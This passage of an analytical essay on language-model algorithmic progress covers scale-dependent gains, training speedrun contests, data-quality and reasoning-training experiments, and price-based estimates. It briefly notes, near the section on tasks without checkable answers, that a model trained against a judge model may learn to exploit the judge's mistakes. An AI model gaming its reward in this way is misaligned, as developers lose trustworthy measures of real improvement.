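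A compute limit could also make new improvements harder to find. An idea that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test, so researchers could abandon it before trying it at a larger scale. But Forethought suggests that if each new level of compute makes different improvements available, a freeze at a very high level might leave researchers with many to find, and the past rate of discovery at small scales would be a poor guide.

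### Progress compared with what?

When improvements depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays constant because Gundlach and colleagues assume it is always 2×.

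Even for one compute budget and one pair of methods, the estimated efficiency gain can depend on which method is given that budget. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while a Transformer needs about 1/230 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with the same budget. Anson Ho described this ambiguity in the definition of algorithmic progress, and here it changes the estimate by a factor of six.

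A forecast for a fixed training budget should compare new methods with the best current ones at that budget. Even a fast-growing efficiency gain over LSTMs doesn't show that next year's Transformer will be better than this year's.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The curves fit the small runs very well. But the 2023 estimate extends them across at least four orders of magnitude, so small changes in the exponents have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the predictions at 10^16 FLOP unchanged. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the exponent alone, so that the curves no longer matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

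The LSTM curve is harder to trust than the Transformer curve, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and comparatively little time on LSTMs. Removing dropout alone, a standard technique of the LSTM era, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at every size might steepen the LSTM curve and shrink the extrapolated gain. All the models processed passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments can't show how the comparison changes with the long documents that current models handle.

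Other evidence for scale dependence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found that the exponent changed little between designs.

Mixture-of-experts models provide evidence from larger runs. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7× gain over ordinary Transformers at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10^20. In both studies the gain increases with compute, but the estimates are far apart. Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2× at every scale, partly because comparisons at equal compute found gains of 2× or less. If the true figure at 10^22 FLOP is 7×, their total gain rises to about 11,800× and the share that depends on scale rises to 97%.

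No comparable measurement exists for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which probably produced much of the recent capability gain. Forethought suspects that its benefit also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. But a conclusive experiment would be hard to design, partly because the benefit depends on all the model's earlier training.

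### A second experiment at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier divided improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. From published results, they estimated efficiency gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs, both of which they classified as compute-dependent. They estimated gains below 2× for the compute-independent improvements. They concluded that language models could keep improving, although more slowly, if compute were frozen.

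They then trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and counted how many steps each version needed to match a baseline model's final loss.

| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
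| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The supposedly compute-independent improvements lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. They would contribute little to a frontier model if that trend continued, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped training long before the models had finished learning.

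The experiment doesn't reliably measure how the gains from the compute-dependent methods change with scale. At the larger size, the published losses for sparse attention and multi-query attention are lower than the baseline's. By the definition of the gain, both should score at least 1×, but the published gains are 0.96× and 0.93×.

FlashAttention shows why operations and training time should be measured separately. It performs the same calculation while moving less data around the chip. At the larger size it saved no operations, but it cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes. That helps a developer with limited chip time, but it would not help one constrained by a legal limit expressed in FLOP.

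### Racing to a fixed target

Public contests provide a longer record of improvement in small training runs than academic experiments do. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model fastest on eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The contest started with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

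According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. djdumpling (2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026.

Over the first 22 months, the speedup averaged about 6.5× a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing methods. METR attributes 6.7× of the speedup to ideas that participants imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to ideas they adapted and 1.6× to ideas they invented (the three factors multiply together). Nearly all of the first 20 records used imported or adapted ideas. The twelfth gained 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released software library.

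Progress slowed once the known methods were in place. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at about three minutes in January 2025. By March 2026 it had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 2.1, or about 1.9× a year. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each additional 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

Two analyses that METR cites compare the speedrun with the original 2019 GPT-2 and find an efficiency gain of 1.6× to 1.7× a year in FLOP. This is close to the 1.6× from the calculation for a frozen budget of 10^18 FLOP, although the two figures cover different years and improvements. At k = 0.168, this rate would correspond to a fixed-compute gain of about 0.08 capability units a year, far below the main estimate of 0.30.

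The speedrun leaves out much of what developers do to improve frontier models. Participants can't choose better training text and don't do any post-training. The low rate therefore suggests that better designs and optimizers alone improve small models slowly, but it doesn't show how fast a developer with a small compute budget could progress using every available method.

The cost of training has fallen faster than the number of operations required. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, calculated that matching the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell by about 2.5× a year, partly because hardware became cheaper.

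Some small-scale discoveries transfer to large models. Participants developed the Muon optimizer for the speedrun, and Moonshot AI later used it to train Kimi K2, which took about a million times as much compute as a small contest run. Zhipu AI also used it for GLM-4.5. But METR warns that the methods that matter for a model with 124 million parameters may be very different from those for models with more than 100 billion.

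### Fixing the time instead

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest of spring 2026 is closer to a measurement at fixed compute. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best model they could on a fixed dataset. The finished model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026, *Parameter Golf*).

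OpenAI's simple starting model scored 1.2244. *Chasing 1.18 BPB* (2026), a participant's account from 30 April, gives the record as 1.1194. CodeSOTA's *Getting started with Parameter Golf* puts the best score below 1.10, an improvement of about 10% on the starting model.

That improvement doesn't translate directly into a yearly rate, because the starting model was deliberately basic and participants could reuse years of published research. The size limit also rewarded techniques that matter less elsewhere. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights several entries that gained by compressing the model's weights more effectively. Another entry continued to train the model on parts of the test text after scoring them. According to the contest guide on Mintlify, participants had another ten minutes for evaluation, so some of the improvement came from compute used outside training.

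A ten-minute limit also doesn't fix the number of FLOP, since faster software lets a participant fit in more operations. The whole run used less than a millionth of the training compute estimated for GPT-4.

### Automated searches

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, also fixes the training time of each experiment. An AI agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes and checks whether the model has improved. It keeps the changes that help and tries again. According to Data Science Dojo, Karpathy let it run for two days on code he had already tuned, and it found about 20 improvements in roughly 700 experiments. Together, the improvements reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2.

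In a 10.5-hour session that adlrocha describes in *Auto-research*, the score improved by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Such a change may suit only one machine or model size. Mintlify records that when Karpathy's project scaled up its own model, the developers found that a batch size chosen for a small model was wrong for a larger one, and doubling it cut training time by about 5%. An automated search that uses only five-minute runs could easily move the batch size in the wrong direction for a larger model.

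These searches can also use far more compute than the run they improve. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on a version of the speedrun that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and training schedule. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than a human record of 2,990. Together, the experiments used thousands of times as much compute as the final run.

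## Gains from better data and post-training

The NanoGPT speedrun leaves out better data and post-training, but developers of frontier models spend heavily on both. Researchers can measure what each contributes by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

### Changing only the dataset

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a contest in choosing training data. Entrants pick one of five compute scales, from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Each scale fixes the model size, the amount of training text, the training code and the settings, so entrants can change only the text itself. They either filter a pool of web pages that the organisers supply or mix in text from elsewhere. Every model is scored on the same 53 tests. The main score, Core, averages results on 22 of them, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100.

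Li and colleagues trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on several public datasets, using 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP each time:

| Training data | Core score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma-V1 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

DataComp-LM introduces its own dataset, DCLM-Baseline. To make it, researchers removed junk and duplicates from web pages, trained a simple classifier to recognise text that resembles helpful answers to questions, and kept the top 10% of documents. The examples used to train the classifier mattered a lot. In a separate test, using Wikipedia articles as the examples of good text lowered the score by about 5 points.

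The contest's longer runs allow a rough, indirect estimate of how much compute the better data saves. Doubling the training text raised the score by 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu and by 4.8 points with DCLM-Baseline. At those rates, DCLM-Baseline's 9.9-point lead over C4 is equivalent to two to three doublings of compute, or about 4× to 8.5×. C4 dates from 2019, so better filtering of public web text reduced the compute needed by roughly 1.4× to 1.6× a year. At k = 0.168, that is a fixed-compute gain of 0.05 to 0.08 capability units a year.

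Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the lead. When Li and colleagues deleted text that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, the model's scores on those tests did not fall. But a filter that favours text resembling answers to questions probably also gives the model practice with the format of the tests.

Datasets that produced better models at small scales also tended to do so at larger ones. Across ten datasets, scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores in runs that used almost 300 times as much compute. This suggests that small experiments can help identify better datasets, although the size of the gain may change with scale.

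The gains from different data improvements can also overlap. Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered the score of one trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points.

### Better data compared with better model design

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that used one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

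At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data increased compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0. Replacing the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) with the 2025 recipe (OLMo 2's) increased it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×. When the researchers changed both, they measured 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. So a developer who already had the 2025 data would have gained little more from the 2025 recipe, at least at this scale. The article describes the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But that percentage could be high even with a fair amount of overlap, since the data effect is so large.

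A gain of 1.57× a year corresponds to about 0.08 capability units, roughly a quarter of the main estimate of 0.30. The experiment leaves out several things that could explain some of the difference. Most of the datasets are selections from the same web crawl, so they don't include text that experts wrote for AI developers or that other models generated. Some model improvements may also help only in larger runs.

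For frontier models, though, the data gain could be smaller than 12×. Strict filtering discards most of the text, so a large run would have to repeat what remains many times, which works less well than training on new text. The article also suggests that a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm. Filtering can also improve a fixed stock of web pages only so much.

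The article argues that measuring efficiency understates the value of better model designs, because their main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. Without them, such runs become unstable or run out of memory. This is a good reason to credit model design for past progress, but it matters less for the fixed-compute gain, because developers would no longer need new ways to make larger runs work if training runs stopped growing.

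### Whether data explains most of the progress

Beren Millidge had argued a stronger version of this claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks models are tested on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

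Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child whose whole education prepares them for an exam will outscore an equally able child who has never seen one. Llama 2 may still recall obscure forum posts from 2008 better than newer models do, but benchmarks don't test that.

He also cites AI developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written questions and answers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He can think of few algorithmic changes since 2022 that had a large effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and he thinks even that depends heavily on good data.

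The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3 also trained on more text. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. The experiment on Patel's website was almost exactly this test. In it, newer data helped, as Millidge argued, but the gain was only about 1.5× a year, far less than he would need for data to explain most frontier progress.

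Anson Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of the argument. He doubts that data explains everything because some studies try to exclude models trained in these ways and still find very fast progress. This is a reasonable objection to an explanation based mainly on distillation, but it is weaker against synthetic data, because the studies can't reliably exclude models trained on it.

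### Reasoning training on a single base model

The effect of post-training is easier to isolate than that of data, because a developer can train a finished model further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 trained only to predict text, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero.

At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. A program checked the answers, and training made the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The company gave the model no human examples of reasoning to copy.

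On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training needed little compute compared with what came before it. The figures below combine the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) with an R1-Zero figure that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite:

| Stage | Chip-hours (Nvidia H800) |
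|---|---|
| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 |
| Ordinary post-training of DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 100,000 |

Reinforcement learning used 3.75% as many chip-hours as pre-training. At k = 0.168, increasing pre-training by 3.75% would have added only 0.006 capability units. Almost all of the improvement on AIME therefore counts as a gain at fixed training compute.

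Reasoning training still accounts for only part of the improvement. A model that has only learned to predict text is bad at following the format of an exam, so even a little ordinary post-training would have raised its score. The finished DeepSeek-V3 is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek had already trained it on the outputs of an earlier R1-series model, which gave it some of the benefit of reasoning training. In addition, AIME is an ideal test for this method because every answer is a number that a program can check.

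### Converting post-training gains into compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for improvements like this, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the compute efficiency gain from a single technique.

They estimated it for a range of techniques using published results. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the best available evidence was often that an improved small model had beaten a larger one. The table shows some of their estimates.

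| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Asking it to think step by step | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
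| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | 5× on science, over 67× on mathematics | 10% | 1× |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | 10× | 2.5% | 1× |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1× |

Anson Ho summarises the usual gain from a single technique as 5× to 30×. At k = 0.168, that would be 0.27 to 0.57 capability units, or one to two years of progress at the main estimate. Models did not improve by nearly that much each time someone found a new technique, so most of these gains must be narrow or overlap. InstructGPT is an extreme case of a narrow gain, and Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much the techniques improve models when combined.

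Reasoning training seems to help with more kinds of task. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its effect in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the score of a reasoning model such as o1, and divided that by the estimated compute of GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's starting point.

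The estimated gain for o1 is about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and around 10× on two sets of mathematics problems. The upgrade from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a similar central estimate, though individual results range from 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores only 0.25 units above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tenfold efficiency gain corresponds to 0.39 units, so this difference is equivalent to a gain of about 4.4×. That is probably a better guide to general capability than the larger estimates from mathematics and science benchmarks, because reasoning helps most in those subjects.

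Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked, including one on working out where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, reasoning models scored at least 5 percentage points higher. Creative writing also showed little benefit. Developers can't easily check whether a story is good, which makes it hard to reward a model for writing a better one. Ho and Berg caution that benchmarks mostly contain questions with clear answers, so a list of benchmarks may make the gains look broader than they are.

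### The cost of longer answers

Some of the tenfold gain comes from using more compute at inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off. By comparing the two settings, Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the longer answers. Because efficiency gains multiply, each half is worth about 3.2×, or 0.19 capability units.

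Even the half of the reasoning gain that comes from training uses some extra inference compute. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If training compute and inference compute per answer were both held fixed, the gain from reasoning would be less than 0.19 units.

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek rewarded only correctness and the required format. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped.

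A developer can also raise a model's score without further training. Having R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%. On the S-curve scale, where equal steps represent equal gains in capability, this gain is about a fifth of the gain from reinforcement learning. The method takes 16 times as much compute to answer each question.

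A cap on training runs wouldn't prevent longer answers. But if the supply of chips stopped growing, longer answers, additional users, experiments and training would all compete for the same chips.

### How methods change the curve for reinforcement learning

Better methods can also raise a model's score at the same reinforcement-learning budget. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how. For a given model and set of training problems, they find that performance follows

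R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved beforehand. A is the ceiling that performance approaches as compute grows. At C = C_mid, the model has made half of the possible improvement, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Most of the choices they tested, such as how to weight different answers, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A, the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61.

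When a change raises the ceiling, the two measures of progress can no longer be converted into each other. With the less precise calculation, no amount of reinforcement learning would get the model to 0.55, so the compute efficiency gain at that score is infinite. The fixed-compute gain is only 0.09 once both versions have approached their ceilings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the related point that reinforcement learning is among the changes that nobody can really quantify as efficiency.

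Gains overlap here too. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time. Most of the resulting versions reached a similar ceiling. The precision fix made little difference to the smaller of their two models, but it helped the larger one.

Some changes to training improve performance only with enough compute. Training on larger batches of problems, or allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed progress at first but eventually led to better performance, so a developer with a small compute budget would do better without either change.

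The value of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. A larger mixture-of-experts model used one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute as an 8-billion-parameter model to surpass the smaller model's final performance. Post-training therefore can't fully replace pre-training, and a cap that kept base models small would probably limit what post-training could achieve.

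### Whether the gains can continue

A developer who keeps using the same method on the same problems will get diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a B of about 2. On that curve, a model has made 50% of its possible improvement at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times.

Most developers may be far from this plateau. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it typically appears only at a late stage that few training runs reach. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits well. In mathematics, predictions from both curves were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Even on the straight line, each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, so further gains need more compute unless the method improves.

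Early reasoning models had plenty of room to shift compute to reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1. If a developer with DeepSeek's compute budget had kept the total fixed and multiplied reinforcement learning by ten, its share would have risen from about 4% to 36%. Pre-training would have had to shrink by a third, which would lower capability by about 0.07 units at k = 0.168. The gains from reinforcement learning could easily outweigh that loss. But a second tenfold increase would be impossible because it would need more than three times the total compute budget.

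Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* likewise concluded that once the industry's reasoning training caught up with the largest training runs, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4× a year, and that progress in reasoning might slow down too.

With total training compute frozen, further gains would have to come from better methods or better training problems. Khatri and colleagues show that methods still had room to improve in 2025, but they tested known techniques and didn't estimate how quickly researchers find new ones. To get better training problems, developers now buy simulated websites, software tools and workplaces in which a model can practise. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. Millidge guesses that spending on data labelling may be growing 3× to 4× a year. A compute cap would not directly stop this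 spending, but matching the historical gain may require it to keep growing.

Tasks without checkable answers are harder to train on. To train R1 to be generally helpful, DeepSeek used another model to judge its answers, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that with more steps, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

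Capabilities kept rising in the second year after the first reasoning models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, 16 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. That is as fast as the trend since reasoning models appeared. But without a figure for GPT-6 Astra's training compute, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from better methods and how much from a larger post-training budget.

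## What developers report and what prices imply

Developers know how much compute each of their models used, so their own estimates could be better than outsiders'. They have published few estimates, mostly without evidence. Prices are public, but they reflect the cost of running models more than the cost of training them.

### Two figures from Anthropic

The best-known figure is "maybe ~4x/year", a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. It is the total effect of improvements he calls "compute multipliers". A 2× multiplier lets a developer spend $5 million on a result that used to cost $10 million. Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2× and occasionally very large ones of about 10×.

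Amodei's estimate of a fourfold yearly saving is in dollars. He starts from a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year (the 16-month halving time of Hernandez and Brown) and notes that this earlier figure leaves out hardware and efficiency, so his 4× appears to include both. If the whole saving were in FLOP, it would correspond to a fixed-compute gain of 0.23 capability units at k = 0.168. If chips gave 1.4× more computation per dollar each year, the remaining saving would be about 2.9×, or 0.18 units.

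Amodei gives no data for his 4× figure. His only example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That is a fall of 6.3× a year, but only in the price customers pay.

More usefully, he says that companies put all the savings into training a better model, and raise the budget as well, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. If he is right, developers under a cap on training compute would apply each new multiplier to the largest run the cap allowed.

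The other figure is in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The footnote estimates that effective compute grew about 35× a year from 2018 to 2024, by multiplying three factors:

- 4.2× from growth in training compute
- 2.8× from better algorithms
- 3× from better post-training

The first two come from Epoch AI's research, so they don't add independent evidence. Anthropic labels the third an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, doubts that Anthropic meant it to be taken seriously.

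The total also looks too high for those years. At k = 0.168, growth of 35× a year would raise capability by 0.60 units a year. Ho and colleagues measured only 0.42 units a year from 2019 onwards, even including the faster period after mid-2024. Either post-training contributed less than 3× a year or k is lower than 0.168.

### The falling price of a benchmark score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged. Unlike the price per token alone, this accounts for the longer answers of reasoning models. They then fitted an equation that predicts the cost from the score and the date.

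Their main analysis keeps only models on the price frontier, dropping any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. To isolate technical progress, they then restrict the data to open-weight models and divide the result by the yearly fall in hardware prices. Any company can host open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware.

| Models included | Yearly price fall, GPQA Diamond | Yearly price fall, practice AIME exams |
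|---|---|---|
| All models on the price frontier | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, hardware prices removed (90% interval) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |

The hardware step assumes that costs fall by 30% a year, which raises performance per dollar by a factor of 1.43. In the cited Epoch AI analysis, however, performance per dollar itself rises by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would make the final figures about 3.5× and 3.6×.

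The choice of models makes a bigger difference. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, meaning the cost rose slightly, though the interval of 0.4× to 1.7× is consistent with no change. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers have other aims, such as speed. That is plausible, but their filter also favours models that happen to do well on that one benchmark for their price.

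### Why running costs say little about training

Running costs depend on a model's size and the length of its answers, not on the amount of training text. A developer who halves a model's size and doubles its training text uses the same training compute, but each token costs half as much to produce. Distillation and better serving software also make models cheaper to run without improving the best model a developer could train.

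Tadepalli nevertheless treats the price-based 3.2× as agreeing with estimates of training efficiency, and gives it half the weight in a pooled estimate. The numbers are similar but may describe different rates of progress. *The Price of Progress* assumes that running compute is proportional to model size, and that model size grows with the square root of training compute. On those assumptions, a 3.2× fall in running compute implies a fall of about 10× in training compute.

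Gundlach and colleagues also measured how quickly scores rise when the price of running the benchmark stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, holding the price fixed roughly halves the rate of improvement on the S-curve scale. On the AIME exams, it lowers the rate by only about 15%. These reductions roughly indicate how much recent progress accompanied higher spending per answer. Comparisons at equal training compute also include that progress.

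### Byrnes's objection

The 2024 study of text prediction, Amodei's essay and *The Price of Progress* all give an efficiency gain of 3× to 4× a year. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that the match is a coincidence. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

He thinks the 2024 figure mostly reflects scale-dependent gains from two old changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He accepts the price-based figure but attributes it mainly to distillation, in which small models learn from the best models and improve as those models do.

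Byrnes is most puzzled by Amodei's figure of 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, and Byrnes reads Amodei's essay as implying a gain of at least 3,000×. Excluding the Transformer itself and proper tuning, he can find less than a tenfold gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. At k = 0.168, that is only 0.04 capability units a year.

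He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware growth twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for data from one another. Its engineers then fix the problem and get back to 60%. They could call this a 1.5× multiplier, but an outsider would see only that the company now performs more operations. Anyone who multiplies that growth in operations by the 1.5× counts the same improvement twice.

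One commenter pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not the rate over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up much, since the easiest discoveries should have come first. Another commenter replied that research teams had also grown.

A third commenter, who drafted the reply largely with Claude, listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that the experiments Byrnes relied on had not tested. The Muon optimizer alone might provide a 2× gain. A researcher who worked on those experiments answered that they covered progress only up to 2023.

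The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suggested that Gopher's much larger collection of books could explain this. Because the older model was more efficient, the example shows a gap between developers rather than progress over time.

The dispute over distillation is harder to settle. One commenter argued that inventing distillation gives a single jump, after which small models can improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this rate of improvement is enough to keep running costs falling. If a better teacher lets a 40-billion-parameter student match the score of an older 100-billion-parameter student, the price of that score falls again even though the distillation method hasn't changed.

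Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year is consistent with a fixed-compute gain of 0.3 units because he deliberately excludes better data, reasoning training and techniques for handling long documents, though he agrees that they all matter. If his estimate is right, these excluded factors must account for most of the gain.

### Fixed operations and fixed chips

The double-counting problem comes from mixing up two budgets, operations and chips. A developer can get more operations from the same chips by raising utilisation, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Going from 30% to 60% doubles training compute in the same time, which adds 0.12 capability units at k = 0.168. If the developer were limited to a fixed number of operations, the same increase in utilisation would finish training sooner but would not produce a better model.

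Training at lower numerical precision has a similar effect. Many chips perform more operations per second when each number uses fewer bits, so a developer who can train at lower precision without losing much quality gets more operations from the same hardware.

Both kinds of improvement have a ceiling. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a number needs at least one bit. One of the replies to Byrnes collected published utilisation figures for large training systems:

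| Training system or model | Year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (one chip) | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38% to 43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The utilisation figures differ by less than a factor of two and don't rise steadily. Engineers have worked hard to keep large clusters efficient as they grew, but utilisation has mostly stayed the same. If the number of chips stopped growing, the same work might raise utilisation instead. Going from 40% to 100%, which is impossible in practice, would add 0.15 units once.

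Byrnes's rough account of nanochat, Karpathy's cheap replica of GPT-2, shows how much the choice of budget matters. Byrnes guesses that the roughly 600-fold fall in training cost over seven years could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Removing the factors one at a time gives the following rates (arithmetic, with k = 0.168):

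| What stays fixed | Efficiency gain over seven years | Gain a year | Capability units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 600× | 2.5× | 0.15 |
| Chips | 100× | 1.9× | 0.11 |
| FLOP | 40× | 1.7× | 0.09 |

These are guesses about a very small model without reasoning training, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

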